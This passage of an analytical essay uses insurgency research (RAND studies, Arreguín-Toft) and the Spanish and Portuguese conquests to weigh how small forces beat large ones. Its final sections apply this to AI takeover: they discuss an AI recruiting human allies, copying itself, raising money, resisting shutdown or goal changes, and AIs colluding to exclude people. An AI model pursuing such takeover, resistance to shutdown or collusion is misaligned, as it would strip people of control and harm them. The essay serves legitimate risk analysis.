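One of Record's cases is the American War of Independence. At Yorktown in 1781, French soldiers and sailors together outnumbered the Americans, and a French fleet kept the British army from escaping by sea. Vietnam also fits his claim. Arreguín-Toft's ratio for that war counts America's fighting allies but not China. Adding China to North Vietnam's side would have made the "weak" side the stronger one, since China had more than 700 million people and an army at least as large as the American one. China committed only a small part of its strength to the war, as did the United States.

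Arreguín-Toft found that weak sides without foreign aid were still three times as likely to win when the two sides' strategies differed. This could be consistent with Record's view that weak sides usually lose without such aid, because the finding is about relative chances. If unsupported weak sides won 10 percent of wars in which both sides used the same approach and 30 percent of the others (invented figures), strategy would have tripled their chances, but most would still have lost.

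Testing Record's claim also requires comparing the winners with the losers. If 80 percent of all insurgencies get foreign help, about 80 percent of the winners will have had it even if it is useless. *External Support to Insurgencies* (Reider 2014) reports that most scholars who have compared several insurgencies think outside support can be decisive. The best-known of these comparisons come from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government.

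### The RAND studies

In *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers*, Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill (2010) studied the 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. They counted a war as an outright government win if the government stayed in power, kept its territory and made no major concessions. They counted a mixed outcome as a win for whichever side did better. Governments won 8 of the wars and lost 22, but 9 of those losses were mixed outcomes.

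The sample may make insurgents look more successful than they are. It includes only insurgencies that finished within the thirty years, and Connable and Libicki found in a separate RAND study that governments do slightly better the longer a war lasts. The Sri Lankan government's victory over the Tamil Tigers, which took more than thirty years, isn't included.

In the main volume of the RAND study, Paul and his colleagues recorded which of 76 factors were present in each phase of each war. Ten of the factors concern whether the government had cut the insurgents' tangible support (recruits, money, weapons, intelligence and sanctuary), wherever it came from. The table covers the decisive phase of each war.

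| Condition in the decisive phase | Government wins (of 8) | Government losses (of 22) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government met at least three of the ten support-cutting factors | 8 | 0 |
| Little or no support crossed the border | 8 | 1 |
| Most people in the war zone favoured the government | 6 | 3 |
| Government forces adapted to the insurgents | 8 | 6 |
| Government used collective punishment and escalating repression | 2 | 18 |

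Tangible support and popularity usually went together, with five exceptions. In Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan, most people in the war zone preferred the government, but the insurgents drew their supplies mainly from abroad and the outcome favoured them. The governments of Turkey and Croatia were unpopular where they fought, but they cut the insurgents' tangible support and won. Turkey did this partly by threatening Syria, which in October 1998 expelled Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish insurgents. Turkish agents captured him four months later.

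On the logarithmic score, knowing whether support was crossing the border removes about 82 percent of the baseline's error, compared with 6.5 percent for knowing whether the strategies matched in Arreguín-Toft's wars. The 82 percent figure is suspiciously high. In a comment under Small Wars Journal's *Lessons from Modern Insurgencies* (2013), John Fishel objected that the researchers on the larger RAND study hadn't tested whether their results could be due to chance. Chance isn't the main worry here, because it would produce the perfect split in the table's first row only about once in six million tries.

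The coding worries me more. The ten factors include insurgents' inability to maintain their numbers or replace their resources, which is close to a description of losing. The researchers knew who had won and chose the threshold of three because it separated the winners from the losers. They also measured support in the decisive phase, when recruits and donors may already have been deserting a losing side. Only two of the ten factors specifically concern support from abroad.

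Paul and his colleagues then looked for the combination of good practices that mattered most. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed for comparing more cases than one person can keep in mind. Each war becomes a row of yes-or-no entries, one for each practice, followed by the result. A computer then removes the entries that make no difference. For example, if two governments with secure borders both won, one with popular support and one without it, the computer removes popular support. The aim is to find the shortest list of combinations that accounts for every result.

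*Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012) found 16 lists of practices that worked equally well at separating governments that won from those that lost. There were so many because effective practices "tend to run in packs": the governments that won had done nearly everything right and the others very little. The analysis therefore can't show that cutting insurgents' support mattered more than, say, good intelligence.

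RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) extended the list to 71 insurgencies completed between 1944 and 2010. It excludes 12 of them from its statistics on the grounds that the end of colonialism or apartheid decided the result. That is reasonable, but it removes wars like Algeria, where France largely sealed the border and lost anyway. Including them would probably weaken the link between cutting off foreign support and defeating insurgents.

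The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013) reports that, in the remaining 59 wars, three conditions were all present in every government win and never all present in a loss. The government's forces could adapt, the government and its troops were committed to the fight, and they had reduced the insurgents' tangible support. When foreign regular troops fought alongside the insurgents, no government won unless it had foreign ground troops too.

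Ben Connable and Martin Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a RAND study, covers 89 insurgencies with a median length of ten years. Among those with a clear winner, insurgents who had a state sponsor won about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent where the sponsor withdrew completely. Sanctuary abroad was also linked to insurgent victory, but only when the host country provided it willingly. Refuge inside the country where the insurgents were fighting may have been as valuable.

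These studies confirm one another less than their number suggests, because the 30 wars came from the list of 89 and the set of 71 includes all 30. Military historians at the Dupuy Institute built their own database of 83 insurgencies, interventions and stabilisation operations since the Second World War. The institute's *Insurgencies, Civil Conflicts, And Messy Endings* counts 42 successes for the counterinsurgents and 11 indeterminate outcomes. The success rate is 51 percent, against 27 percent in RAND's first set. Part of the difference must come from including interventions and stabilisation operations, where the opposition may never have amounted to an insurgency. But about a third of the 42 successes didn't bring lasting stability, which leaves about 28 durable successes in 83.

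### Patrons choose whom to back

States that fund foreign rebellions want something in return, so they have a reason to avoid hopeless causes. Suppose 50 insurgencies each have a 60 percent chance of winning, another 50 each have a 20 percent chance, and foreign support makes no difference. If states back 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, supported insurgents will win 52 percent of their wars on average and unsupported ones 28 percent. Support would then appear to nearly double the chance of victory.

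Idean Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham found in 2011 that foreign support was most likely for moderately strong rebel groups. Patrons gain little from backing very weak groups, and very strong ones have less need to accept a patron's conditions. Patrons may also withdraw because their clients are losing, which would explain some of the fall from 67 to 20 percent.

The most useful cases for judging the effect of foreign support are those in which a patron withdrew it for reasons of its own. In March 1975 the Shah of Iran, who had been arming Kurdish rebels in Iraq, stopped supporting them in exchange for Iraqi concessions on the two countries' river border. The rebellion collapsed within weeks. Yugoslavia closed its border to the Greek communists in July 1949, largely because they had sided with Stalin against Tito, the Yugoslav leader, and they had lost by October.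 By then the Greek army had received a great deal of American aid, so the border closure doesn't fully explain their defeat. The Kurdish case is better evidence, although Iraq had already been gaining ground against the rebels.

Governments have patrons too, but the comparison is probably biased the other way, because outside powers tend to step in when a government is in trouble. In Libicki's earlier count for RAND, quoted in the Fabius Maximus blog post *A look at the history of victories over insurgents*, outside powers intervened in 29 of the 89 wars. Governments that got foreign troops or bombing did no better than those that got no significant help, and those that got only money or advisers did worse. In the 2013 study, governments with foreign forces on their side won 14 of 28 wars, about the same rate as the rest. Foreign troops may well have kept some governments from falling.

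Connable and Libicki warn that foreign help can also leave a government unable to manage alone. The communist government in Kabul survived for three years after Soviet troops left in 1989, while Moscow kept sending money, food and fuel. Russia stopped this aid at the beginning of 1992, and the government fell that April.

### Afghanistan, Ukraine and Syria

After 2001 the Taliban's leaders settled in and around the Pakistani city of Quetta, where American troops couldn't follow them. Between 2002 and 2018 the United States gave Pakistan about $33 billion, including payments for its military help, while parts of the Pakistani state sheltered the Taliban. Washington could put only limited pressure on Pakistan because many supplies for American troops went through Pakistani ports and roads. RAND judged in 2010 that mountains and old smuggling routes made the border virtually impossible to seal.

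The Afghan Taliban, who once sheltered in Pakistan, now help insurgents fighting Pakistan's government. A UN monitoring team reported in July 2025 that the Pakistani Taliban had about 6,000 fighters and substantial support from the Taliban government in Kabul. Pakistan had fenced most of the border by then. In October 2025, Pakistani and Afghan forces fought along the border for several days.

Ukraine's regular army is fighting another regular army, so sanctuary matters there in a different way. In early 2022 Russia had about 144 million people and 900,000 in uniform, and Ukraine had about 41 million and 200,000, a ratio of about 8 to 1 on Arreguín-Toft's scale. By early 2025 Ukraine had mobilised some 880,000, and the ratio was roughly 3 to 1. Such a sharp shift towards equality would probably keep the war off his list of asymmetric wars.

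Ukraine could afford an army of that size because its allies covered much of the rest of its budget, which let it spend its own taxes on soldiers. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, counted about €267 billion in aid over the first three years, including €114 billion from the United States and €132 billion from Europe. The weapons arrived through Poland and other NATO countries, which Russia did not attack, presumably because it feared a war with the alliance.

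The order of events also makes the effect of aid hard to measure. Many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and most heavy weapons came only after Ukraine had held the city. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for about a week, and Russia retook most of the territory Ukraine held in Russia near Kursk. But the Russian attack had begun before the suspension, and Ukraine's supply road was already under fire. New American aid almost stopped that year, but European governments replaced much of it, and in December the European Union agreed to lend Ukraine another €90 billion.

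In Syria, the government lost the protection of its foreign backers. Iran, Hezbollah and, from 2015, the Russian air force had kept President Bashar al-Assad in power through more than a decade of civil war. By late 2024 Russia was concentrating on Ukraine, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the strongest rebel group, had been training and building drones in the north-western province of Idlib since a 2020 ceasefire, with Turkish troops positioned between it and Assad's army. Turkey still had more than 20,000 soldiers in Syria in June 2025, according to Reuters.

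The Syrian rebels attacked on 27 November 2024 and entered Damascus on 8 December. President Putin said later that month that 350 rebels had entered Aleppo while 30,000 government and pro-Iranian troops left without a fight. He had an interest in blaming Assad's army rather than Russia's absence, and the figures may be exaggerated. But the army gave up city after city with little resistance, and Assad's order on 4 December to raise soldiers' pay by half came too late to matter. More Russian bombing might have slowed the rebels, but it is less clear that it would have saved a government whose own soldiers wouldn't fight for it. In the 2013 RAND study, no government won without committed troops of its own, whatever help it had from abroad.

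## Small invading forces that conquered large societies

Most of the weak sides described so far were defending their own country and won when a stronger army went home, but a weak side can also be the invader. In the early sixteenth century, a few small European forces sailed to places they barely knew and took over societies thousands of times their size. Arreguín-Toft's data begin in 1800, so they exclude these wars. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) used three of these conquests to argue that a small AI might need few resources to take over the world.

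### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon, against the wishes of the island's governor. The Aztec empire, an alliance of three cities in central Mexico led by Tenochtitlan, ruled several million people. It mostly collected tribute from the towns it had conquered and left their rulers in place. Some neighbours, above all Tlaxcala, had never submitted. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for a couple of weeks that September and then joined him. In November he entered Tenochtitlan with several thousand of their warriors, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him.

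In May 1520 Cortés hurried back to the coast, where the governor of Cuba had landed a force about twice the size of his own to arrest him. He bribed some of its officers, attacked at night and took most of the men into his army. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died during the rising. On 30 June the Spaniards fled, losing hundreds of their men and probably more than a thousand Tlaxcalans. Tlaxcala took in the survivors, who would otherwise have had little chance.

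Over the next ten months many towns changed sides, and so did much of Texcoco, the second city of the Aztec alliance. Smallpox, which had arrived with the force from Cuba, killed Moctezuma's successor and many people on both sides. The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521. By then Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats built for the lake around the city and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. The city fell on 13 August.

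Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. The Inca empire had 8 to 10 million people, of whom only about 100,000 were ethnic Incas, according to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025). An epidemic had probably killed the emperor in the late 1520s, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro arrived and invited him to meet in the town of Cajamarca on 16 November 1532.

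The historian James Lockhart, who traced the lives of the Spaniards present, counted 168 of them. Atahualpa left an army of tens of thousands outside the town and came with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards charged out of the buildings around the square, killed a large part of this escort and captured him. For eight months he gave orders from captivity, which kept his army from attacking and brought in a huge ransom of gold and silver. Pizarro executed him anyway and marched on Cuzco, the capital, posing as a friend of the defeated brother's party. He entered it in November 1533. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Huanca and the Cañari, supplied him with soldiers, porters and food.

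Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had crowned as a puppet, rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco with an army that Spanish writers put at 100,000 or more. He wiped out four columns of reinforcements but couldn't retake the city, which had about 190 Spanish defenders. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall writes that fewer than 1,000 Andeans fought beside them at first, and more than 4,000 after two of Manco's brothers joined the Spaniards. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

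Portugal had little more than a million people, and it hoped to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by holding the harbours that the trade passed through. Its commander Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, on the west coast of India, early in 1510, lost it within months and retook it in November with around 1,600 Portuguese. Timoji, an Indian privateer, had suggested the target and supplied ships and men. In 1511 Albuquerque captured Malacca, on the strait between India and China, with about 1,200 men, some of them Indian, and local Chinese merchants lent him boats. In 1513 he attacked Aden, the port that guards the Red Sea, and failed, so the old trade route through Egypt stayed open. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513 is therefore too generous.

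### Kokotajlo's argument

The conquistadors won without god-like powers. Kokotajlo was arguing against the simple view that an AI starting in a laboratory with little money would need such powers to take over, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He described this view later in 2020 in a short talk (Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*).

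The invaders had better technology, but their enemies could and did kill them. Their handguns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords, and many of them swapped steel armour for the Aztecs' padded cotton. In several of Albuquerque's battles the other side had more cannon. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better.

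He guesses the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained through experience. Spaniards had been overthrowing local rulers in the Caribbean for a generation, and the Portuguese had been raiding and fortifying the African coast for most of a century. Pizarro could copy Cortés, whom Atahualpa had never heard of. The invaders won even though they knew little about their targets at the start and fought among themselves. Cortés fought other Spaniards in 1520, and Pizarro's men fought each other for years.

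Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would need an edge over its opponents only about as large as these conquerors had over theirs. It might not need new physical technology, and the war might be between people who took its advice and people who didn't. He adds that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

His talk also explains such conquests by describing military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In this model, a would-be ruler has to become what game theorists call a Schelling point, the person everyone rallies behind because they expect others to do the same. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can begin with very little.

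If this model is right, the usual comparison of 500 soldiers to 5 million people, or one to 10,000, is misleading. By Kokotajlo's ranges, the siege of Tenochtitlan involved 81,000 to 201,000 attackers and 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The attackers could have been outnumbered by as much as 3.7 to one, or have outnumbered the defenders by as much as 2.5 to one. Even the attackers' worst case is short of Arreguín-Toft's five to one. The puzzle is how a few hundred foreigners came to lead an army that size.

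### Disease and disorder

Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease. An epidemic kills rulers and commanders, breaks the chain of command and leaves fields untended, so a state that loses half its people may lose far more than half its strength.

Kokotajlo replied that even a 90 percent loss of strength only reduces a gap of 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He still amended his conclusion to say that a small force with modest advantages could conquer a large region "in times of chaos & disruption, at least".

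He then decided to read more history, and in *predictions questions about conquistadors* he recorded what he expected to find, with probabilities, and later scored himself. He was 80 percent confident he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox. Afterwards he put the chance definitely above 10 percent and possibly above 50. Cortés had controlled Mexico through Moctezuma for months before the disease arrived, the uprising against him followed a massacre by his own men, and smallpox also ravaged his allies in Tlaxcala.

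Some of Kokotajlo's other predictions did less well. Aztec scouts had followed Cortés closely from the beginning, and Kokotajlo couldn't decide whether Aztec leaders had really been worse diplomats. He had ranked steel armour as the most important technology but later ranked horses first, and he thought the boats on the lake might have been indispensable. Peru matched his expectations, and Pizarro had even interviewed Cortés before setting out. After reading three histories, Kokotajlo withdrew the amendment about chaos and restored his original claim.

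The main book used for these scores was William Prescott's account of the two conquests, from the 1840s. Prescott told the story as the achievement of brave and resourceful Spaniards, in a tradition that many historians now reject, so his book is poor evidence on whether Spanish cunning decided the outcome. Kokotajlo also scored his own predictions, and several were vague enough to leave him some choice in how to score them.

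Albuquerque doesn't help much against the objection about disease either. Unlike the other two conquerors, he had no epidemic on his side, but he also didn't take over a large society. Robert Clive of the English East India Company would have been a better example. At Plassey in 1757 he had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the ruler's army, had agreed beforehand to change sides, and his troops stood by while Clive won. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler, and within eight years it was collecting the taxes of one of India's richest provinces.

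Bengal suggests that a small force can conquer a large society without the help of an epidemic. But the Mughal empire, to which Bengal nominally belonged, was falling apart, and many of Bengal's own generals and bankers wanted a new ruler. Peru had just had a civil war. Mexico in 1519 was not in chaos, but it was full of people who hated the Aztecs. These cases suggest that the target may have to be divided, though not necessarily in chaos. That condition doesn't rule out much, since most empires contain people who would like to see them fall, and it's easy to find divisions in a state after it has lost.

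### The historians' view

One commenter advised Kokotajlo to read Restall, John Thornton and J. C. Sharman instead of Prescott. All three would object to the question he began with. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books on the Spanish conquests, Dyck (2024) calls the question "How did a small group of Spaniards defeat the armies of massive Indigenous empires?" misleading because it adopts the conquistadors' own version of events.

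Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* rejects the ideas that a few exceptional men achieved the conquest, that they were the king's soldiers, that all of them were white, that the conquest was complete within a few years, and that European civilisation was superior. He describes the conquistadors as armed entrepreneurs who followed an established routine, which included finding local allies. Many Black Africans and far more native people fought on their side. When he updated the book in 2021, he criticised his own phrase "native allies" because local rulers had often sought out the Spaniards.

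That changes the answer to Kokotajlo's puzzle about why no local ruler exploited the invaders' quarrels and ended up in control. The Tlaxcalans did exploit the invaders to some extent. They had been losing a decades-long war with the Aztecs, and the Spaniards gave them a military advantage that the Aztecs couldn't match. Stefan Rinke, in one of the books Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region. Tlaxcala kept its own government and some privileges under Spanish rule. But Spain came to rule everyone, Tlaxcala included, so if the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés, they misjudged what would follow him.

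Thornton's *A Cultural History of the Atlantic World* (2012) compares Mexico and Peru, where Europeans took over existing states, with regions where they displaced the inhabitants and with most of Africa, where they had to deal with independent rulers. His earlier work on Angola shows that European weapons alone achieved little there. A Portuguese expedition landed in 1575 with a royal charter to conquer the country, but an African coalition crushed its army on the Lukala river in 1590. The Portuguese made real progress only after 1617, when they hired the Imbangala, bands of African mercenaries.

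Sharman disputes the theory that Europe's armies were generally better than everyone else's. Kinkel (2019), reviewing his book *Empires of the Weak*, summarises the theory as saying that between 1450 and 1750, guns and new fortresses forced European rulers to raise larger and better-trained armies, which required larger bureaucracies to run them. Sharman (2018) replies in *Myths of military revolution* that overseas expeditions such as Cortés's had no mass army or bureaucracy behind them. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference to strong non-Western states. In the same period the Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese built huge land empires. Europeans did so only in the Americas, as StrategyPage notes in its review of the book, and Sharman thinks disease mattered more there than military superiority.

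Sharman's argument fits Albuquerque's conquests well. The Portuguese could hold Goa and Malacca because the great land powers of Asia cared more about farmland than harbours, and Portugal avoided threatening them where they were strong. Kokotajlo doubts this because he finds it hard to believe that the Ottomans or an Indian state wouldn't have seized the ocean trade if they could have. The naval record gives his doubt some support, since Portuguese fleets repeatedly beat larger ones, most famously off Diu in 1509.

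Even if Europeans had no general military advantage, they may still have had one in Peru. Jared Diamond points out in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that in four battles on the way to Cuzco, groups of 30 to 110 Spanish horsemen routed thousands or tens of thousands of Inca soldiers. Allies can't explain all of that, because foot soldiers who have never faced cavalry are very vulnerable to it on open ground. Such an advantage also helps explain the alliances, since the Tlaxcalans had fought Cortés before they joined him and knew what his men could do.

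### The expeditions that failed

Famous conquests can't show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo argues that he didn't cherry-pick his examples, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and Spaniards conquered both at the first serious attempt. He said, when asked in his talk about conquistadors who failed, that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around, found little and starved.

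The invaders' record is worse than that. The table lists thirteen of the best-known Spanish expeditions on the American mainland in the 25 years after 1517. The numbers are approximate and exclude native companions, who sometimes numbered in the thousands.

| Began | Leader and target | Spaniards | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1517 | Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán | 110 | The Maya killed about half |
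| 1519 | Cortés, Mexico | 500 | Conquest |
| 1521 | Ponce de León, Florida | 200 | Driven off, leader died of his wound |
| 1524 | Alvarado, Guatemala | 400 | Conquest, after years of war |
| 1526 | Ayllón, Atlantic coast of North America | 600 | About 150 came back |
| 1527 | Montejo, Yucatán | 400 | Driven out by 1535 |
| 1528 | Narváez, Florida | 300 | Four survived |
| 1531 | Pizarro, Peru | 168 at Cajamarca | Conquest |
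| 1534 | Alvarado, Quito | 500 | Sold his army to Pizarro's partner |
| 1535 | Almagro, Chile | 500 | Turned back |
| 1536 | Jiménez de Quesada, Colombian highlands | 170 on arrival | Conquest |
| 1539 | De Soto, southeastern North America | 600 | About half died |
| 1540 | Coronado, southwestern North America | 350 | Turned back |

Four of the thirteen expeditions succeeded, or 31 percent. A full list would include many obscure expeditions and probably give a lower success rate. In Kokotajlo's defense, five of the nine failures were in North America, where the Spaniards found no empire to take. Excluding those, four of eight succeeded.

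The method worked where a state already collected tribute from many subject peoples, because the invaders could capture its ruler, recruit its enemies and take over its revenue. The Maya of Yucatán were divided into a dozen or more small states, with no single ruler to capture, and the Spaniards needed three campaigns over about twenty years to subdue the north of the peninsula. The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697.

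In Asia and Africa, Europeans usually failed when they marched inland against a large state. Ming fleets beat Portuguese squadrons off southern China in 1521 and 1522. The kingdom of Kandy, in the mountains of Sri Lanka, destroyed Portuguese armies in 1594, 1630 and 1638. These peoples already had horses, steel and guns, and the diseases Europeans carried were not new to them. Judging only by Mexico and Peru would therefore greatly overstate a small invading force's chances in most of the world.

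### Winning by recruiting the other side

Cortés and Pizarro won by getting people to fight for them, which changes the balance of material power much faster than getting people to stop cooperating with a stronger army, as guerrillas do. Suppose an empire can raise 100,000 warriors, 20,000 from its core and 8,000 from each of ten provinces. The invaders and a friendly neighbour together have 10,000. If six provinces stop sending men, the empire still outnumbers its enemies by 52,000 to 10,000. If those six provinces join the invaders instead, the empire is outnumbered by 58,000 to 52,000.

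Each defection encourages the next, as with the surrenders in Afghanistan in 2021, and a province that plans to defect does best to do so early, while its help is still valuable. The process can also reverse. Some towns joined Cortés and then abandoned him, and he might well have lost everything in the summer of 1520 if Tlaxcala had done the same.

Time works against a small invading force, whereas it usually helps guerrillas fighting a foreign army. Cortés needed about 28 months from his landing to the fall of Tenochtitlan, and Pizarro needed a year from the ambush to Cuzco. The wars in which Arreguín-Toft's weak sides did best lasted almost five years on average. An invader whose advantage lies in surprise and unfamiliar weapons loses it as the other side learns. According to Alan Covey's history of the conquest of Peru, which Dyck also reviews, the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish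 prisoners to make gunpowder. By then, though, the Spaniards held the capital and had thousands of Andean soldiers.

Like any occupier, the conquerors then needed the population's cooperation. At first they got it with little effort, because they left most local lords in place and collected the tribute people already paid. Later epidemics killed so many people that large revolts became harder.

The Spaniards had no such system to inherit in southern Chile, where the Mapuche lived without a central ruler and had time to learn how to fight them. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had worked as a groom for the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, escaped and taught his people how to fight cavalry. In 1553 they killed Valdivia and all the men with him. After another victory in 1598, the Mapuche, who by then had their own cavalry, drove the Spaniards out of every mainland town south of the Biobío river.

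## Whether these findings apply to people against a superintelligence

The Mapuche kept their independence partly because they had decades to learn how the Spaniards fought. People at war with a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, might have much less time, and their enemy might learn faster than they do. Nobody has fought such a war, so writers who argue about how it would end reason from what they think intelligence can do and from comparisons with past wars, animals and machines.

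### The dispute over who would win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, titled a chapter of their 2025 book "We'd Lose". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence would win but hard to predict how, just as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without knowing which moves it will play. They extend the claim to an AI no cleverer than a moderate human genius, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster than people and work without breaks.

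*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a book review, quotes the book's comparison of a war between people and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would certainly lose the battle, but the Vietnamese communists and the Taliban lost most of their open battles against better-armed troops and still outlasted them. The comparison therefore depends on the assumption that a superintelligence could turn victory in battle into victory in the war.

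MIRI's *The Problem* explains the advantage a superintelligence would have by comparing it to, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do. They would get through nearly two centuries of thinking every week. The paper accepts that technology wouldn't advance that fast, because experiments take time.

The advantage of thinking faster depends on how much of the work it can't shorten. Suppose people would need ten years to develop a new weapon, and unavoidable tests and construction take up a tenth of that time. Thinking 10,000 times as fast would cut the ten years to about one. If the unavoidable share were a hundredth, the project would take about five weeks. MIRI expects the share to be small, because very fast thinkers would work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations since every real test is expensive.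 Kraus agrees that such methods could save a great deal of time but doubts that they would make radically new technology easy to develop, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs of roughly human ability could kill, enslave or confine everyone. He starts from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing power it would take to train an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware.

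These numbers depend on a forecast that human-level AI will arrive around 2036, and they would change if computing were cheaper or more expensive. Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it.

Katja Grace doubts that an AI somewhat smarter than one person could do what a whole society can. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in today's America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even though the mathematician John von Neumann was one of them.

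The hundreds of millions of AIs Karnofsky describes would be more like a society than a single genius, and Grace accepts that a large group of AIs might outdo a large group of people. But she expects companies to sell the AIs' work and keep the proceeds. The AIs' discoveries would then spread through the human economy, and people with good AI tools might stay close behind the best AIs. She and Karnofsky disagree mainly about whether AIs would build up their own power or add to everyone's.

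The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman wrote in 2022 that skill at processing information matters less over longer periods, because the world becomes too hard to predict. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that humans became powerful through technology, so people should worry less about how clever an AI is than about how much power they give it.

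In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They could neither show nor rule out that an AI could kill everyone by any of these means. To do so, an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep running without human maintenance. The study tests the claim that everyone would die, which is stronger than the claim that people would lose, because most defeated societies survive in some form.

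### Which side would be weaker

If an AI already controlled most factories, weapons and power stations when the fighting began, people would be the insurgents, and Vietnam would be a natural precedent. If people still controlled them, the AI would be the weaker side, and whatever helped the Vietnamese communists might help the AI.

We can't tell from Arreguín-Toft's power ratio which of these would be the case. Suppose the AI has 400 million copies, in line with Karnofsky's estimate, and the rest of the world has 8.3 billion people and about 27 million soldiers. If every copy counts as both an inhabitant and a soldier, the world's power ratio to the AI is only 0.7, which makes the AI the stronger side. If copies without bodies count as neither, the AI has no material power. What the copies could do would depend on the machines and people they controlled.

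In late 2026 people hold nearly all the material power. They own, build, supply and repair the data centres on which AI systems run. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee debated when this might change. Cotra guessed that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. She estimated that factories have made thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and said that they weren't yet very useful. Some AI systems have raised money. AI Frontiers reports that a chatbot with its own social media account acquired over $50 million in cryptocurrency in donations from its audience, though the value of such holdings swings wildly and a person set up the account. Strategic ability is harder to measure. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances,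 in an online league of human players, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. AI systems have since become far better at long and complicated tasks on a computer, but beating governments that are trying to shut them down is a different test. MIRI argues that nobody can safely run that test, because an AI with no real chance of taking over may behave differently from one that has.

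### If people were the insurgents

Mack's explanation applies only when the strong side can lose the war and carry on much as before. An AI might be in that position if it could also get what it wanted elsewhere, or didn't care much about the distant future. Grace notes that humans rarely plan a century ahead, so developers may have little reason to train AIs that do. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI with goals unlike ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because groups and species with conflicting goals have often found ways to coexist.

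MIRI expects an AI to have far more at stake. People could switch it off, change its goals or build a rival, and any of these would stop it from achieving its aims. An AI in that position couldn't withdraw the way France and the United States did. It might still give in, as the white government of Rhodesia did, but only if continuing the war looked worse.

A superintelligence might also lose little by fighting a long war. If the strong side in the attrition model could replace most of its losses by copying software, it might lose only 0.1 a year instead of 1, and last a century instead of 10 years with the same limited stake. Chips and power stations take much longer to replace than software, so people could still inflict heavy losses by destroying them faster than the AI could rebuild them. But people could not count on grief or war-weariness on the other side.

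The political part of Mack's argument applies only if the strong side can be divided. Many copies of one AI with one goal would have no elections, draft or rival parties. If the world's AIs differed, they might oppose one another. Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence appears there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help stop any single AI from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these agents on their side, so the agents would be more likely to make a deal with each other that excludes people.

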